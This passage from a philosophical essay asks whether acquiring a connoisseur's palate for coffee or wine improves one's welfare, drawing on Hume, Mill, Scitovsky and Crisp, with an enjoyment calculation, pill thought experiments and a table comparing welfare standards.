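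Rocklage, Rucker and Nordgren (2017) explain in *The Evaluative Lexicon 2.0* that the program scores emotion separately from how extreme an opinion is. So these results don't contradict McAuley and Leskovec's finding that experts' beer ratings are more extreme, since an expert can give a beer five stars and describe it calmly. Experts may also be calmer about bad beer, which would be an advantage.

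To measure enjoyment more directly, we could randomly assign people to a coffee-tasting course or an unrelated course, then ask them over the following year how much they enjoy each cup as they drink it. We should include the coffee they get at work and on trains, because a connoisseur may enjoy the cups she chooses but dislike the others.

### When ordinary coffee gets worse

Hume says that a very delicate palate can be "a great inconvenience both to a man himself and to his friends", but that a delicate taste for wit or beauty is always desirable, because it is the source of the finest and most innocent enjoyments. Yet he also says that greatly inferior beauty pains people who know the best of its kind. If so, someone who loves string quartets may suffer in a shop that plays bad music, just as a coffee connoisseur suffers in an office with bad coffee. It isn't obvious, then, why only the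 coffee connoisseur's taste is inconvenient.

The size of the cost depends on how often the connoisseur can get good coffee. Suppose we could measure enjoyment on one scale. As a novice, the drinker has 30 cups of B a month and gets 6 units from each, or 180 in total. After training, she gets 9 from a cup of A but only 4 from a cup of B. If she drinks A on k days and B on the rest, her total is:

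9k + 4(30 − k) = 120 + 5k

This is more than 180 only if k is greater than 12, so with these numbers, she gains by training if she can have good coffee on at least 13 days a month. After his sake tasting, Roberts may have fallen below his own break-even point.

In the blog post in The Chronicle of Higher Education, a hypothetical drinker refuses to learn about wine because she would then have to spend more to get drunk. She can accept that fine wine is better and still have a practical reason not to want it. Similarly, a novice could agree with everything the connoisseur says about aroma and sensibly skip the tasting course.

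The economist Tibor Scitovsky gave the best-known defence of skilled consumption in *The Joyless Economy* (1976). He distinguished comfort from stimulation. People soon stop noticing comforts, while music, literature and good conversation can go on giving pleasure because they keep offering something new. But people need skill to enjoy these things, and Scitovsky thought that Americans learned too much about earning money and too little about enjoying life.

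On this view, the novice may not keep getting 6 units from each cup. After ten years of B she may hardly notice it, while the connoisseur still has new coffees to try. This is a good argument for learning to enjoy varied, cheap things, such as most recorded music, but a weaker one for acquiring a taste that only one expensive bottle satisfies.

### A pill for cheap wine

Suppose a free and harmless pill would make a $10 wine taste to the connoisseur exactly like her favourite $90 wine. If she wants the expensive wine only for the experience of drinking it, she should take the pill and save $80 a bottle.

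The connoisseur should also take the pill if Bentham was right that a person's welfare consists only of her experiences. Crisp tests this idea by imagining that someone spies on you for years and you never find out. If only experiences matter, the spy hasn't harmed you. People who think the spy has harmed you may also feel that the pill would deprive the connoisseur of something, even though she couldn't taste the difference.

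But if she refuses the pill, it may be because she wants to taste what is really in the glass, wants other people to see the label, or just dislikes taking pills. To find out which, we could offer her a powder to add to the bottle that makes the cheap wine chemically identical to the expensive one. If she accepts the powder but refuses the pill, she probably cares about tasting what is there. If she refuses both, she may care about the vineyard, the age of the wine or what her guests think. To check whether she just dislikes pills, we could ask if she would take one to recover a lost sense of smell.

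A second kind of pill would make her like the cheap wine as much as the expensive one without changing how either tastes to her. She would still notice that the cheap wine was thin, but she wouldn't mind. The appreciation training that Crolic and Janiszewski tested has a similar but smaller effect.

If she refuses the second pill, she could follow Hume, who thinks a good judge gives each quality the praise it deserves, and say that it would be a mistake to enjoy a thin wine as much as a great one. She can't object that the pill would make her taste things that aren't there. If she accepts the pill, she presumably thinks of her dislike of cheap wine as a nuisance and not as an insight. Both choices make sense, and a connoisseur on a tight budget might accept the pill even if she agreed with Hume.

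The blind tastings suggest that some novices already like cheap wine as much as expensive wine, so they have much of what the pill offers. A connoisseur who would gladly take the pill might therefore wonder why she trained. She could answer that she now enjoys great wine more than she ever enjoyed cheap wine, and that the pill would let her enjoy every cheap bottle as much as she now enjoys great wine.

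### Three verdicts on one drinker

Suppose the coffee drinker who has 30 cups a month can get A on only 10 days and drinks B at the office on the other 20. Whether training made her better off depends on the standard we use.

| Standard | As a novice | As a connoisseur | Better off as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | 30 × 6 = 180 units | 10 × 9 + 20 × 4 = 170 units | novice |
| Satisfied preference | gets a coffee she ranks first on 30 days | gets a coffee she ranks first on 10 days | novice |
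| Accurate appreciation | doesn't notice whether coffee is aromatic | notices whether each cup is aromatic | connoisseur |

If a better café opened near her office and she could have A on 15 days, her pleasure would rise to 195 units. She would then be better off as a connoisseur by the standards of pleasure and accurate appreciation, but still worse off by the standard of satisfied preference, because as a novice she got what she most wanted every day.

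Mill would not be troubled by that last result. He says that a being with a low capacity for enjoyment has the best chance of satisfying it fully, and that people who infer that such a being is happier are confusing happiness with contentment. A defender of satisfied preference could reply that we should ask which whole life the drinker prefers instead of counting mornings. But as a novice she may have preferred a life without training, and as a connoisseur she may prefer the life she has, office coffee included. We would still have to decide which of the two preferences to use.

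Pleasure is hard to measure. The 6, 9 and 4 units were assumptions, and we can't work out numbers like these from her choices. We could ask her to rate each cup, but people who rate films become stricter with experience, and coffee drinkers may too. If she gave B a 6 as a novice and gives it a 4 now, she may be enjoying it less or just rating it more strictly.

Accurate appreciation is easier to test, at least in part, since a blind tasting would show whether she can detect aroma. It is less clear that this ability benefits her. Mill thinks only enjoyable things make a person's life better. On his view, noticing that the office coffee is flat does nothing for her unless she enjoys noticing it. Crisp finds this too narrow and thinks many things add value to a life independently of enjoyment. Even if he is right and accurate perception is one of those things, she may be no better off for ranking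 C above B. She can be right that C is aromatic and B isn't, but valuing aroma over mildness may be one of the differences in taste that Hume considered blameless.
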